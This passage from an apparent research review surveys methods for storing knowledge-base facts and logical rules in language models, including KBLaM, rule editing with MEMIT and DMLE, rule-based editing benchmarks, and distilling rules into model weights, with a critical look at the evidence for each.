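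KBLaM's attention weights show which triples it draws on most, and these were usually the relevant ones. That gives users some evidence for the answer, but a high weight doesn't prove that the triple determined it. KBLaM also compresses each value to a fixed length, so it can lose exact names and numbers.

Later designs handle larger knowledge bases. In *AtlasKV* (2025), the computing resources used for the knowledge base grow with the cube root of its size, so a thousand times as many triples need about ten times the resources. *SR-KI* (2025) tested up to 40,000 entries and found a marked weakness on questions involving several entities. These systems store facts but have no reasoner to apply rules to them. Wang, Isazawa and colleagues leave multi-step reasoning to future work.

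### Writing in rules

A rule has to hold for cases that the training text doesn't mention. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, altered 200 rules of maths and physics. One altered rule defines the geometric mean of two numbers as $\sqrt{a+b}$ instead of $\sqrt{ab}$, so for 16 and 9 it gives 5 instead of 12. On two Qwen models, the editing method MEMIT stored the edits 97% to 98% of the time but scored only about 20% on a test of whether the formula, the description in words and the numerical example agreed.

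Of the three forms of a rule, formulas and descriptions depended mostly on early layers, and numerical examples on middle layers. The DMLE method edits both groups of layers and scored 85% to 88% on three models and 46% on Llama-3-8B. DMLE wrote in all three forms together, while MEMIT wrote in each one separately. Writing all three forms into the same layers gave 82.5% on Qwen2-7B, compared with 87.6% for DMLE, so most of the improvement over MEMIT probably came from stating the rule in every form. The choice of layers mattered more for applying the rules to numbers, where the score rose from 51% to 65%. DMLE scored only 52% on leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

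Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, used rules to test edits to the facts in language models. A program found rules in a large collection of triples, and a language model wrote questions based on them. Scores were up to 24% lower for facts that the rules implied from the edits than for the edited facts. This gap is weak evidence about reasoning, partly because one of the rules is that married people share a citizenship. A husband doesn't become Australian because his wife does, so a model that ignored the rule could be right. The experiments also used GPT-2, an old model that did badly even on the edited facts.

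The most direct evidence about rule bases comes from older work. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned the model Macaw-Large with the semantic loss, which penalises answers that break the rules. The model became more accurate and more consistent, even about things absent from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the facts that serve as the rules' conditions did poorly, because about 90% of these facts were false and the model learned to call almost everything false. When the training data included more of the rules' conclusions, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as the semantic loss on conclusions the model hadn't seen. *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2023) put a plain-text rule in a model's prompt, then trained the model to reproduce what it had computed there without being given the rule. This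 took fewer examples than learning the rule from examples alone.

### Extracting rules and training them back in

No published experiment appears to have extracted rules from a language model or its training data, trained them back in and measured the result, but several cover part of the process:

- *From LoRA to Language* (2026) recovers hidden rules from fine-tuned models. In a text-based game, one model still followed its hidden rule 92% as well when the researchers kept only the changes to its lookup-table layers, and 7% as well when they kept only the changes to attention.
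- *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) obtains rules from a language model but puts them in a separate logic program.
- *RIMRULE* (2026) derives rules from a model's failures on training tasks and supplies them when the model is in use, without changing its weights.
- *ChainEdit* (2025) finds rules in an external collection of triples, keeps those the language model judges to be generally valid, and uses them to work out which related facts to write in with each edit.

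ChainEdit comes closest, although its rules come from outside the model and it writes their conclusions into the model, not the rules themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the model also learns from conclusions. It writes down the implications of a passage and then trains on them, much as in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues.

A developer with a knowledge base built from the training data could have a reasoner derive its conclusions and fine-tune the model on them. This would suit a small set of facts, but the number of conclusions can grow quickly. A knowledge base can rank 1,000 buildings by age with 999 facts, each comparing a building with the next oldest, and one rule, that if x is older than y and y is older than z, then x is older than z. Writing out every comparison would take 499,500 sentences.
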